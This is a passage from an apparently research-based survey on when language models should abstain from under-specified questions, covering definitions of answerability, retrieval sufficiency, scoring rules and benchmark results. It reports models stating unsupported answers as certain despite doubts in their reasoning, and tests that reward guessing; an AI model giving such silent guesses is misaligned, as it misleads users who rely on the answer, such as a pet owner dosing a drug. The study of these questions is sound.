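Their system generates candidate answers, uses a second model to judge whether each pair conflicts, and classifies the question by the pattern of conflicts. It scored an F1 of 89 on ambiguous questions and 90 on unambiguous ones. Three methods that rely on how much the answers vary scored about 65 on ambiguous questions but between 0 and 40 on unambiguous ones, because they flagged far too many questions as ambiguous. A Qwen model prompted with Lee and colleagues' definitions and asked to reason step by step scored 87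 and 88, so much of the improvement may come from the definitions alone.

Looking for conflicts between answers does not deal with questions that lack necessary information. Lee and colleagues left out questions that depend on the user or the date, such as "What's my IP address?", and the newspaper question without a town is of the same kind. Whether answers conflict can also depend on their wording. For example, two titles can both be good, but "the title should be X" conflicts with "the title should be Y".

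A second repair keeps the requirement of exactly one supported answer but applies it only to questions that ask for a single value. This suits the word problems that Fan and colleagues and Gu and colleagues use, and it keeps the definition exact. But the definition then excludes many everyday requests. Lee and colleagues labelled 948 of the 1,013 human-written instructions they took from the Dolly-15K dataset as open questions, although they chose this dataset partly for such questions. The restricted definition also wouldn't cover a request for a title when the user forgets to include the story.

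The third option is to count acceptable responses and call a question answerable if it has at least one besides abstaining. "Exactly one" would no longer work, because even Janet's problem has many acceptable responses, from "11" to a full explanation. This option handles titles, advice and partial answers, but people may disagree about what is acceptable. Some users would accept "540 metres, if each sprint is 60 metres", which would make the sprint problem answerable even though it doesn't state the length of a sprint. The definition would also become circular, because it was meant to establish when a model may acceptably answer.

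## What belongs to the context

We can count supported answers only after deciding what may support them, because almost no question can be answered from its text alone. Suppose James runs 60 metres a day and someone asks how far he runs in a week. The answer, 420 metres, depends on a week having seven days, which isn't in the question.

Let B be all the background knowledge a reader may use in addition to the context c. The count then becomes |F(c ∪ B, q)|. If B is empty, the question about James has no entailed answer. If B includes the length of a week, the question has one. If B included every true statement, even the question about the dog's dose would be answerable, because B would include the dog's weight. Applying the definition therefore requires specifying what B contains.

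Readers need background knowledge even to work out what a sentence means. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but nothing about the situation cannot tell who "he" is, when the speaker said it, or whether the man has a bad habit or has caught his sleeve in a tool.

### From definitions to facts about the user

Some background knowledge is much safer to assume than the rest.

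| Kind of knowledge | Example | How much it varies | Does it belong in B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60 × 7 = 420 | Not at all | Yes |
| Definitions | A week has seven days | Very little | Yes |
| Conventions | 3/4 is 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States | By country or setting | Only if the setting is clear |
| Typical values | A pizza has eight slices | From case to case | No |
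| Facts about the user | The dog weighs 12 kilograms | From person to person | No |

The boundaries of the context are not sharp. Most people would say that someone who works eight hours a day works 40 hours a week, although multiplying by seven, as in the calculation of James's 420 metres, gives 56. A week has seven days in both cases, but for working hours a convention about working days overrides the literal reading.

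Typical values are riskier because they make one answer likely without ruling out others. In Gu and colleagues' pizza problem, a reader could assume the usual eight slices, but that would leave Jenny with 1⅓ slices, an unlikely answer. A model can answer using a typical value if it labels the value as an assumption, but the question remains under-specified.

General knowledge doesn't include the dog's weight. The weight belongs to the context only if the owner has given it, perhaps earlier in the conversation.

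### Defaults and silence

Readers also rely on assumptions that are usually true but have exceptions. In *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described a pattern common to many of them: "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume…" One of his examples is a travel system that assumes a passenger lives in Palo Alto unless it can deduce another home town. A blank home-town entry is not enough to justify the assumption. If the system also has a rule that people live where their employer is, it must first try to deduce the home town from the employer's location.

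Another of these defaults is that an action leaves everything unchanged unless the reader can deduce otherwise. For example, painting a box doesn't move the cube next to it. This default lets the reader conclude that Janet, who had 12 eggs and ate one, has 11 left.

A third is the closed world assumption, which treats anything not listed as false. If an airline's schedule shows no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, a traveller concludes that there isn't one. Reiter warns that this presumes perfect knowledge of the subject. If the schedule's compilers didn't know whether the airline flew to Chicago, the traveller couldn't conclude from a missing entry that it didn't.

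In *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980), Reiter describes default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. For example, a reader who learns that Janet also dropped a few eggs can no longer conclude that the answer is 11.

Defaults do not explain why readers assume that Janet dropped no eggs but don't assume a length for James's sprints. Grice's maxims of quantity help explain the difference. Speakers should make a contribution "as informative as is required" and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

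A listener who expects speakers to mention any relevant fact the listener doesn't already know can learn from what they leave out. Someone who knew that Janet had dropped some eggs would mention it when asking how many are left, so the omission suggests that she dropped none. Nobody needs to mention that a week has seven days, because the listener already knows it. But sprints have no standard length that a listener could fill in, so it is a mistake to leave the length out of a question that depends on it.

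This reasoning works only if the speaker knows what matters. Patients who don't mention their other medicines may be taking none, or may not realise that medicines can interact. Their silence is like the missing entry for Chicago, so a model should ask whether they take anything else.

### Closed and open readings

On the closed reading of a question, B contains arithmetic, definitions and shared conventions, but facts about the world have to come from the passage. On the open reading, B also includes what the model knows. The SQuAD 2.0 question about who discovered *Y. pestis* is under-specified on the closed reading because the passage names nobody. On the open reading it is answerable, and the answer is Alexandre Yersin. The sprint problem is under-specified on both readings when the length of the sprint is left out.

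The right choice depends on what the user wants. A lawyer who asks when payment is due under a contract wants the closed reading, because an answer based on what most contracts say could mislead. A tourist who pastes in a page from a guidebook and asks when the castle was built would probably accept the date from any source.

The open reading, which adds background knowledge B to the passage, has two complications. First, if B is what a particular model knows, the same question can be answerable for a large model and under-specified for a small one. It is cleaner to define B as public knowledge and treat a model's ignorance as a separate reason to abstain. Second, a passage can contradict public knowledge, as when a novel makes Edinburgh the capital of England, so B has to be a default that the passage can override.

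Models may switch between the readings depending on the context they receive. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) tested six models on SQuAD 2.0 and three sets of scientific questions. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when unsure, then removed each passage or replaced it with one from another question. On SQuAD 2.0 questions that the original passage answered, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with that passage, 40% with no passage and 100% with an unrelated one. A likely explanation is that any passage makes the task look like a reading test, while a question alone looks like a test of general knowledge.

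Whether answering without a passage is an error depends on how "context" is read. Wen and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-3.5's failures to abstain on biomedical yes-or-no questions and found that about 90% of the answers were correct. GPT-3.5 also answered questions that referred to "they" or "this study" without having the research paper they were about, which was a mistake on either reading.

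All six models tended not to abstain on yes-or-no questions. On the biomedical set, none ever abstained when the passage was unrelated. The prompt was partly responsible, because it included an instruction to answer such questions "yes" or "no". Two of the models abstained much more without that instruction.

### Sufficient context in retrieval

The choice of reading matters in practice for retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's context. When such a system gives a wrong answer, the passages may have lacked the answer, or the model may have misused passages that contained it. To separate these cases, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question Q as having sufficient context C if and only if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C.

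"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, as a place could be for a question about someone's birthplace. It may still be false if the passage is wrong. A system can therefore apply the definition without knowing the correct answer, as it must in practice.

Joren and colleagues class contradictory and inconclusive contexts as insufficient, although "there exists" sounds like a requirement for at least one answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. They regard the context as sufficient once it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. That conclusion relies on geography from outside the passage and on the default assumption that Ali lives in the Paris he left from, since a Texan on holiday in France could take the same train.

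Their definition differs from the exactly-one-answer rule when the question is ambiguous. Suppose the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They consider this context sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?" because it contains the answer whichever Mia the user means. Under the exactly-one-answer rule, the question is under-specified because it has two answers.

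To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a rater. The rater lists the questions it must settle, including any about hidden assumptions, answers them, and outputs 1 if the context is sufficient or 0 if it is not. With one worked example, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the text gave the right label 81% of the time.

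They then used the human labels to see how models from mid-2024 behaved when the context was insufficient. GPT-4o abstained on 62% of these questions, answered 15% wrongly and got 23% right. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 50%, answered 40% wrongly and got 10% right. These percentages come from only about 50 questions.

Joren and colleagues report that, on three larger benchmarks, the best models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions that the rater marked insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passage contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest from its training. One such question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married… with Children*. The passage listed the film's actresses, but the model had to supply the role.

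On the closed reading, the model should have abstained there. Joren and colleagues take the open reading when they describe ideal behaviour: the model should answer if the context and its own knowledge are together enough. Their definition of sufficient context leaves out the model's knowledge, so they don't recommend abstaining whenever the context is insufficient. They combine a rater's verdict on whether the context is sufficient with the model's stated confidence to predict whether its answer will be wrong. Abstaining on the riskiest cases raised the share of the model's answers that were correct by 2–10%.

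### Checking that information is absent

A verdict of "insufficient" doesn't identify the missing information. In *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025), a small Llama model first describes what is missing five times, with some randomness, and a program picks the description closest in meaning to the others. GPT-4o then looks for that information in the passage. If GPT-4o finds it, the context counts as sufficient.

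Judgments are repeated because single ones are unstable. One passage reports that Metallica "saw their 2004 earnings rise to $43.1 million" thanks to a tour, and the question is how much they earned from the tour. One run accepted the figure, while another rejected it because it covered all of the band's earnings that year. The dataset labels the context sufficient, though that reason for rejecting the figure seems sound.

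Jain and Garimella compared their method with Joren and colleagues' rater, running the rater's prompt on GPT-4o. They first removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without any passage, which took out more than half of two popular Wikipedia-based sets. Their method was right on 79% of questions about BBC articles, compared with 64% for the rater. It did worse than the rater on SQuAD 2.0 (70% against 83%) and FaithEval (58% against 78%).

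The losses occurred largely because the checker allowed more inference than the benchmarks did. For example, it accepted "next year" as the time of a chief executive's resignation when the benchmark required a precise date. When Jain and Garimella told the checker to reject inferences and require explicit matches, accuracy rose to 84% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90% on FaithEval. They conclude that sufficiency is a matter of degree and that users should set the strictness to suit the task.

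The improvement on FaithEval is weak evidence for the method because the researchers used only the benchmark's unanswerable questions, so a checker that always returned "insufficient" would have scored 100%. One of the questions does show the danger of a lenient setting. The question is who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria, and the passage lists the companies that run trains there. The lenient checker accepted that the operators probably owned the lines, but the sentence deleted from the passage had described them as government-owned.

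### Looking up and asking

A model with a search tool can add to its own context, so it may still be able to answer when a public fact is missing. It still can't answer when the missing fact is one that only the user knows, so the right response depends on which kind of fact is missing.

| Question | What is missing | Who has it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered *Y. pestis*? | A name | Public sources | Search |
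| How much prednisone should my dog have? | The dog's weight | The user | Ask |
| Is my flight on time? | The flight number, then its status | The user, then public sources | Ask, then search |
| Who won the 2030 World Cup? | The winner | Nobody yet | Explain that it hasn't happened |

Models don't reliably make these distinctions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied what they call over-searching, continuing to search when more searching cannot improve the reply. They collected 594 answerable questions and 594 that were unanswerable because the answer was unknown, a premise was false or the question was under-specified. Nine models answered them with and without a Wikipedia search tool.

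Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Under-specified questions had by far the lowest abstention rates, at 27.7% without search and 22.0% with it. For example, a small Llama model without search responded to "Who was playing when the shooting started?" by asking which shooting the user meant. After one search, it named the band that was on stage when a shooting began at an Ohio nightclub in 2004.

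The average exaggerates the harm for most models because much of the fall comes from Hermes 3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, and by about 4 on under-specified questions. These differences are small for a study whose judge model agreed with a human on 84 of 100 replies. The low abstention rates on under-specified questions are better supported than the effect of search, since every model abstained on fewer than a third of these questions with or without search.

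More searching didn't help. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches allowed to OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven. Its abstention rate fell from 52% to 46%.

One reason may be that documents rarely mention what nobody knows. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question was flawed or had no answer. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when every retrieved document contained such a sign, and less than 20% of the time when none did. The documents may not have caused all of this difference, since a question that is famous for having no answer is easier to recognise and more likely to have documents about it. Private facts, such as the weight of the user's dog, are usually not on any web page.

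Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question that explained why the information was unavailable. Across six models, this raised the abstention rate only from 50.2% to 53.8%. Warning the models that a question might be unanswerable raised it to 60.2%, and adding worked examples to the warning raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases.

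One of those worked examples is "What is the weather like?", for which the recommended reply is "I don't know". A model with a search tool could do better by asking which town the user is in and then looking up the weather.

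## Why abstain, and what counts as abstaining

Gu and colleagues want a model to abstain whenever a question is under-specified. This advice doesn't follow from the definition alone. The number of answers a context supports is a fact about the question, while the advice is about what to tell the person who asked it. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with roughly four premises:

1. If the context supports no single answer, any single answer rests on an assumption the asker did not make.
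2. Stating it as the answer presents that assumption as given.
3. The asker may rely on the answer, and may be unable to see the gap.
4. Withholding the answer and giving the reason costs less.

The argument is convincing for the dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. A model that replies "60 milligrams" has assumed that the dog weighs 12 kilograms. If the dog weighs 4 kilograms, the right dose is 20 milligrams, and the owner will give three times that amount. The owner could uncover the assumption by dividing 60 by 5, but someone who would think to do that probably wouldn't have needed to ask. The model could ask for the weight instead, which takes a few seconds. Other cases are less clear, and every premise has exceptions.

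### Unstated assumptions

One objection is that the asker often did make the assumption. People who ask "When did the war end?" after reading about two wars usually have one in mind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks about phones and gets a reply about mobile phones, but meant landlines. The paper leaves such cases out of its theory because nobody can tell from the question and reply alone that the reply is wrong. So the premise is safer if it refers to an assumption the asker did not *state*. The model may still guess correctly, but it can't confirm the guess from the context.

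When the context contradicts itself, a model has to change the question in a different way to answer it. If the context says both that Janet had 12 eggs and that she had 10, answering "11 left" discards one of the asker's statements instead of adding an assumption. The model still settles something that the asker left unsettled.

The premise fails for questions that accept many answers. If a user asks for a prime number, "7" is correct on any assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues made an exception of this kind when they left a set of date-dependent questions out of their benchmark, because these typically have more than one answer and they did not consider abstention desirable. But they kept a companion set of questions that omit a place, such as the country the user is asking about. The number of answers doesn't explain why they treated the two sets differently. A more likely explanation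 is that people who don't mention a date usually mean the present, while there is no obvious default country.

Listeners may know that every answer rests on unstated assumptions, but an unqualified "540 metres" gives them no sign that the model supplied the sprint length of 60 metres. That length is not a shared default, unlike the assumption that Janet dropped no eggs. Showing the calculation helps only a little, because in 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 the invented 60 looks exactly like the two 3s, which came from the question.

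The second premise fails for the reply "540 metres, if each sprint is 60 metres", because the reply states its assumption. The argument therefore applies only to unsupported answers given without qualification, and it leaves open whether a model may answer if it states its assumption. The qualification has to be where the asker will read it. By default, Kirichenko and colleagues judge only a reasoning model's final response, so a doubt expressed only in the chain of thought doesn't count.

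### Seeing the gap

The asker often knows the missing fact, which is a good reason for a model to state its assumptions. James's coach knows that the sprints are 50 metres long and would notice a reply that mentioned 60-metre sprints. But stating assumptions does not help people who don't know that a fact matters. Patients who have not mentioned their other medicines will see nothing wrong with advice that assumes they take none.

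The experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues gives some idea of how well people notice missing information when they look for it. Volunteers marked each question as answerable or not, then wrote down either the answer or what was missing. Some questions were worth more points towards a bonus payment. The volunteers' written responses to these questions were slightly more accurate, but the improvement seems to have come from the answerable ones. The larger reward therefore did not clearly help people identify missing information in this small study. The volunteers also knew to look for missing information, whereas a user reading a confident reply has not been warned and already has an answer.

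Some users won't rely on the answer, because they are solving a puzzle for fun or can easily check it. The third premise allows for this, since it is only that the asker *may* rely on the answer. How much that possibility matters depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs w, and abstaining is worth 0. If n answers are compatible with the context and all are equally likely, a guess is right with probability 1/n, so on average it is worth

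1/n − w(n − 1)/n = (1 − w(n − 1))/n.

The expected score for guessing is positive when w is less than 1/(n − 1). If Janet had 10 or 12 eggs and ate one, she has 9 or 11 left, so n = 2 and the expected score is positive as long as w is below 1. With w = 0.5, it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so guessing is better than abstaining even though the question is under-specified.

The next table applies the same formula to three questions from earlier sections, treating the possible answers as equally likely.

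| Question | Possible answers | Guessing pays if w is below | Value of a guess if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many eggs are left, if Janet had 10 or 12 and ate one? | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Which number is gone from the blackboard, if the list may start anywhere? | 4 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| How many of Janet's 11 remaining eggs are brown? | 12 | 0.09 | −0.38 |

The fourth premise is therefore false when mistakes are cheap and there are few candidates. However, the calculation assigns no value to the reason that comes with a good abstention. If the model asks how many eggs Janet had, and the user replies, the user gets the right answer after one more exchange. Let c be the cost of that exchange, so that asking is worth 1 − c. If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, asking beats guessing when

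c < (1 + w)(1 − p).

For Janet's 9 or 11 eggs, with w = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Guessing is better than saying nothing, but asking is better than guessing unless the extra exchange reduces the value of a right answer by three quarters. This assumes the user is still there and knows the missing fact. A model working through a thousand forms overnight may get no reply to a question until morning.

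Gu and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining too often may frustrate users or withhold useful information, and that how readily a model should abstain is partly a policy decision for whoever deploys it. Tsvilodub and colleagues argue that real requests are so often vague that a model should abstain only in critical cases, not on every under-specified request. Their rule differs from abstaining whenever a question does not have exactly one supported answer.

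### Chow's rule

The answers are rarely equally likely. If the most likely one has probability p, giving it is worth p − w(1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than w/(1 + w). This is a version of a rule much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Gu and colleagues cite as earlier work on abstention, deals with systems that classify patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject a pattern instead of classifying it.

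Chow's rule is to reject a pattern when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how heavily a rejection is penalized relative to an error. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of patterns. With the scores used here, the threshold is w/(1 + w), which is 1/3 when w is 0.5, 0.9 when w is 9 and 0.99 when w is 99.

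The rule also implies that guessing is least worthwhile when all the answers are equally likely. With n possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n, so if guessing is worthwhile when all are equally likely, it is at least as worthwhile when one is more likely than the others.

Suppose that Janet has one of the 100 tickets in a raffle with a single prize, and someone asks whether she won. The context allows both "yes" and "no", so the question is under-specified, but "no" is 99% likely. With w = 0.5, answering "no" is worth 0.99 − 0.005 = 0.985, and its value stays positive until w reaches 99. Looking up the result first would be worthwhile only if the penalty for doing so were less than 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.015. The question about 9 or 11 eggs also has two compatible answers and no entailed ones, but it calls for a different response.

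A model should sometimes abstain even when an answer has a 99% probability of being right. Suppose a drug is safe for 99% of patients and causes a dangerous allergic reaction in the rest, and a patient who hasn't mentioned allergies asks whether it is safe. If a wrong "yes" does a thousand times as much harm as a right one does good, the expected value of answering "yes" is 0.99 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01, so the model should ask about allergies instead.

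Even when a question has exactly one supported answer, whether a model should give its answer depends on how confident it is and on the penalty for being wrong. For example, a model may be only 60% sure of its answer to a competition problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses w points, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4w, which is 0.4 if w is 0.5 and −3 if w is 9.

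We can tell from the count whether the model needs more reasoning or new information to become more certain. More reasoning can raise the 60% to nearly 100%. But if Janet was equally likely to have 10 or 12 eggs to begin with, only new information can raise the chance of guessing the number correctly above one half.

Applying Chow's rule to missing premises has two difficulties. It needs probabilities, and it's hard to say how likely James's sprints are to be 60 metres long. It also treats all mistakes alike, although giving 600 milligrams of a drug instead of 60 is much more harmful than giving 62.

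### Norms of assertion

Another way to complete the argument is to add a rule about what one may assert, whatever the consequences. One of Grice's maxims is not to say things for which one lacks adequate evidence. Some philosophers defend a stricter rule, that people should assert only what they know. Raffles are a standard example. If Janet has a ticket and you haven't heard the result, you can tell her that she has probably lost, but it would be wrong to tell her flatly that she has lost, even though she almost certainly has. Adding more tickets to the raffle doesn't seem to change this.

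A rule against asserting what one does not know fits the definition of answerability better than an appeal to the harm of wrong answers does, at least if "supported" means entailed. When the context entails no answer and the model has nothing else to go on, it does not know the answer, so it should not assert one. The argument then depends mainly on the premise that presenting an assumption as given is wrong even when it does no harm.

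But the strict rule forbids too much if only entailment counts as knowledge, since even "Janet has 11 eggs left" depends on a default assumption. The rule also doesn't determine which permissible reply is best, since asking, hedging and listing the possibilities all avoid asserting something unknown. And a user can set the rule aside by asking for a best guess, and then "probably 100 metres" is a better reply than asking for the length.

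So the number of supported answers is not enough to determine what a model should do. That also requires either an estimate of how likely and how bad the possible outcomes are, or a norm of assertion, and the norm still allows several replies.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models set w to zero, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one possible response would score 1, so some answer has a nonzero chance of scoring, while abstaining always scores 0.

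They illustrate the effect with two imaginary models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never makes anything up. Model B is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. B gets the higher score, although most users would be better off with A. A developer who chooses by score will therefore pick B.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair reply containing made-up facts. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking for clarification or for a true but less precise answer. For example, a model asked for someone's birthday gets no credit for correctly answering "sometime in autumn",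 though it might score a point by guessing "September 30".

Their main concern is questions that have a right answer the model does not know. The incentive to guess is the same when a benchmark includes an under-specified question by mistake. The answer key still lists one answer, so guessing what the question's author meant may score a point, while asking for clarification will not. The proof is about the tests, though, and does not measure how much of the guessing by actual models comes from training and selecting them to do well on those tests.

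Exam boards have dealt with the same problem by deducting marks for wrong answers. The SAT, an American university entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This is 1/(n − 1) for n options, so a blind guess scored zero on average. Kalai and colleagues propose something similar for existing benchmarks. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and that mistakes carry a penalty of t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 and 9 when t is 0.9. (They print 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which doesn't match their formula.) This is Chow's rule again, with the threshold chosen first and the penalty calculated from it.

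They want the threshold stated in the instructions because a model otherwise has no basis for setting how often to abstain. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a high penalty would favour models that abstain often, and a low one would favour models that rarely do. With a stated threshold, one model could do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

Their later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), again attributes hallucinations to the way models learn to predict text and to accuracy-based tests that reward unwarranted guesses. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable, but that models can avoid false statements by abstaining.

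The proposed scoring would still give zero to both a useful request for information and a bare "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues admit that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions.

### Choosing a response

When the sprint problem omits the length of a sprint, a model can respond in at least six ways. It can say what is missing ("The problem doesn't say how long a sprint is"), ask for the length ("How long is each sprint?"), or give a conditional answer ("Nine times the length of a sprint"). It can also list some cases ("450 metres if each sprint is 50 metres, 900 if it is 100"), assume a length and say so ("540 metres, assuming 60-metre sprints"), or assume one silently ("540 metres").

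Only the last of these is a clear target of the four-premise argument. The other five avoid presenting an unsupported answer as certain, and which of them is best depends on the situation.

Asking a clarifying question works well when the user is present and knows the missing fact. Telling the user what is missing is better when they may have to get the fact from someone else, or when several facts are missing and asking about each one would be tedious.

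The context fully supports a conditional answer, such as "5 milligrams per kilogram," and giving one saves an exchange. However, the user has to complete the calculation and may get it wrong. A 22-pound dog weighs 10 kilograms and should get 50 milligrams, but an owner who multiplies 22 by 5 will give it 110 milligrams. If the model asks for the weight and the unit, it can do the conversion itself.

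Listing the cases works well when a question has two or three possible answers, such as 9 or 11 eggs, or the end date of each war. Tang and colleagues showed in their work on contradictory problems that the list can quickly become long. A formula is better than a list for a quantity that could take any value in a range, such as the length of a sprint.

Assuming something and saying so is attractive when one assumption is much more likely than the others. Suppose that the assumption is right for 80% of users and that a further exchange costs 0.1. Asking is then worth 0.9. Answering with a stated assumption is worth

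0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

if every user who meant something else notices and corrects the model. But if half of those users overlook the assumption, the value falls to 0.89 even when wrong answers do no harm, and lower when they do. Whether to assume openly or to ask therefore depends heavily on how many people read the caveat.

A less precise answer can also be useful. Kalai and colleagues describe the aim as the most useful response that the model is confident enough to give. For a dog known only to weigh less than 10 kilograms, the answer "less than 50 milligrams" is no use for measuring out a dose, but it might stop the owner from giving a dangerous one. Adding a probability to a precise guess does not always improve it, as in one of their examples, where a model says it is "1/365 certain" that someone's birthday is March 7th.

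### What the judges accept

Researchers have to classify each of these replies as an abstention or not, and they draw the line in different places. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, to include caveats and partial answers, and the instructions for their judge model describe what counts for each type of question. For an under-specified question, a reply counts if it asks for clarification or covers several perspectives. For an ambiguous one, it may answer every reading as long as it acknowledges the ambiguity. If a question has a false premise, correcting the premise counts, so "Leopards don't have wings" is an abstention when the question is whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. A single answer without any disclaimer does not count.

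Gu and colleagues define abstention as explicitly avoiding commitment to an unsupported answer, and they apply this definition in three ways. To score replies to questions from AbstentionBench, they use its judge's instructions without the descriptions for each type of question. To check that judge, five people labelled 300 replies, accepting expressions of uncertainty and requests for clarification as abstention but rejecting replies that assumed unstated conditions. The judge's labels matched theirs 96% of the time. The training judge, GPT-4o, has stricter instructions. It accepts a reply as abstention if it explicitly says the information is insufficient, and it treats a formula with variables as an answer, as Fan and colleagues' judge does.

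The table compares the instructions for the AbstentionBench judge with those for Gu and colleagues' annotators and training judge.

| Response | AbstentionBench judge | Annotators | Training judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the gap | Accepts | Accept | Accepts |
| Asking | Accepts | Accept | Not covered |
| Conditional answer | Unclear | Unclear | Rejects |
| Listing the cases | Accepts | Unclear | Probably rejects |
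| Assuming and saying so | Probably accepts | Reject | Probably rejects |
| Assuming silently | Rejects | Reject | Rejects |

The standards agree on how to classify replies that name the missing information, replies that silently assume it, and, where the instructions cover them, replies that ask for it. They differ over the replies in between. A model that always stated its assumption clearly and then answered could do well by Kirichenko and colleagues' standard but fail every time by the standard Gu and colleagues' annotators used. Abstention rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless most replies fall into the clear categories. The 96% agreement suggests that most replies in Gu and colleagues' sample did.

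The training judge also receives only the last two paragraphs of the final answer. If a reply starts by saying that the length of a sprint is missing, and several paragraphs later ends with a worked example that assumes 60 metres and gets 540 metres, the judge receives that result without the warning.

In both studies, the judge's instructions include the benchmark's own label for whether the question calls for abstention, which is another possible source of error. Kirichenko and colleagues warn their judge that the label may be unreliable, but when a reply is borderline, the label could still tip the judge towards "yes" on an under-specified question and "no" on an answerable one. This would make models look better than they are.

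The researchers checked the judge against their own labels for 300 replies, using half to refine it and the other half to test it. The small Llama model they chose found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it called abstentions were correctly labelled. GPT-4o found only 77% of the abstentions, but was right 96% of the time when it called a reply an abstention. The researchers could also label a reply a partial abstention, an option the judge did not have.

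## How language models respond to under-specified questions

Language models answer many under-specified questions instead of abstaining, sometimes even after noting the gap. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 grade-school problems with a number removed. In 95.5% of cases, the model expressed doubt in its chain of thought that the problem was solvable, but it abstained in only 16.5%. Later studies found the same mismatch in other reasoning models. They differ on how much of the failure to abstain it explains, because models also often fail to notice that information is missing.

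### Longer replies to incomplete problems

Fan and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with five models that had no reasoning training. All twelve date from 2024 or early 2025. The models answered four sets of under-specified questions and, for two of the sets, the complete originals. The table gives results for the grade-school problems. Length is the average number of tokens in a reply, including any chain of thought.

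| Model | Type | Length, complete problem | Length, number missing | Abstained when a number was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Ordinary | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Ordinary | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |
| Phi-3 medium | Ordinary | 216 | 210 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Ordinary | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
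| o1-mini | Reasoning | 449 | 762 | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| s1.1 32B | Reasoning | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

When a number was missing, the ordinary models wrote slightly less, while the reasoning models wrote 1.7 to 4.4 times as much, which Fan and colleagues summarise as two to four times. The seventh reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, averaged 4,780 tokens on the incomplete problems. Its listed length for complete problems is the same as s1.1's, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error.

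Writing more did not lead to more abstention. s1.1 wrote the most and abstained the least. But o1 more than doubled the length of its responses and still had the highest abstention rate in the table, so a reasoning model can do at least as well as an ordinary one.

On the other three sets, abstention depended heavily on the type of question. When the story and the question obviously did not match, most models abstained more than 80% of the time, although s1.1 and QwQ did so only about 57% of the time. OpenAI's three reasoning models abstained on 66% to 78% of the formulas with unassigned letters, DeepSeek-R1 on 6% and QwQ on none. Nearly every model did poorly on the competition problems, where a reader has to set up the equations to find what is missing. Gemma 2 abstained on 38.5% of these, GPT-4o on 15.4% and DeepSeek-R1 on 3.8%, which is apparently two problems out of 52.

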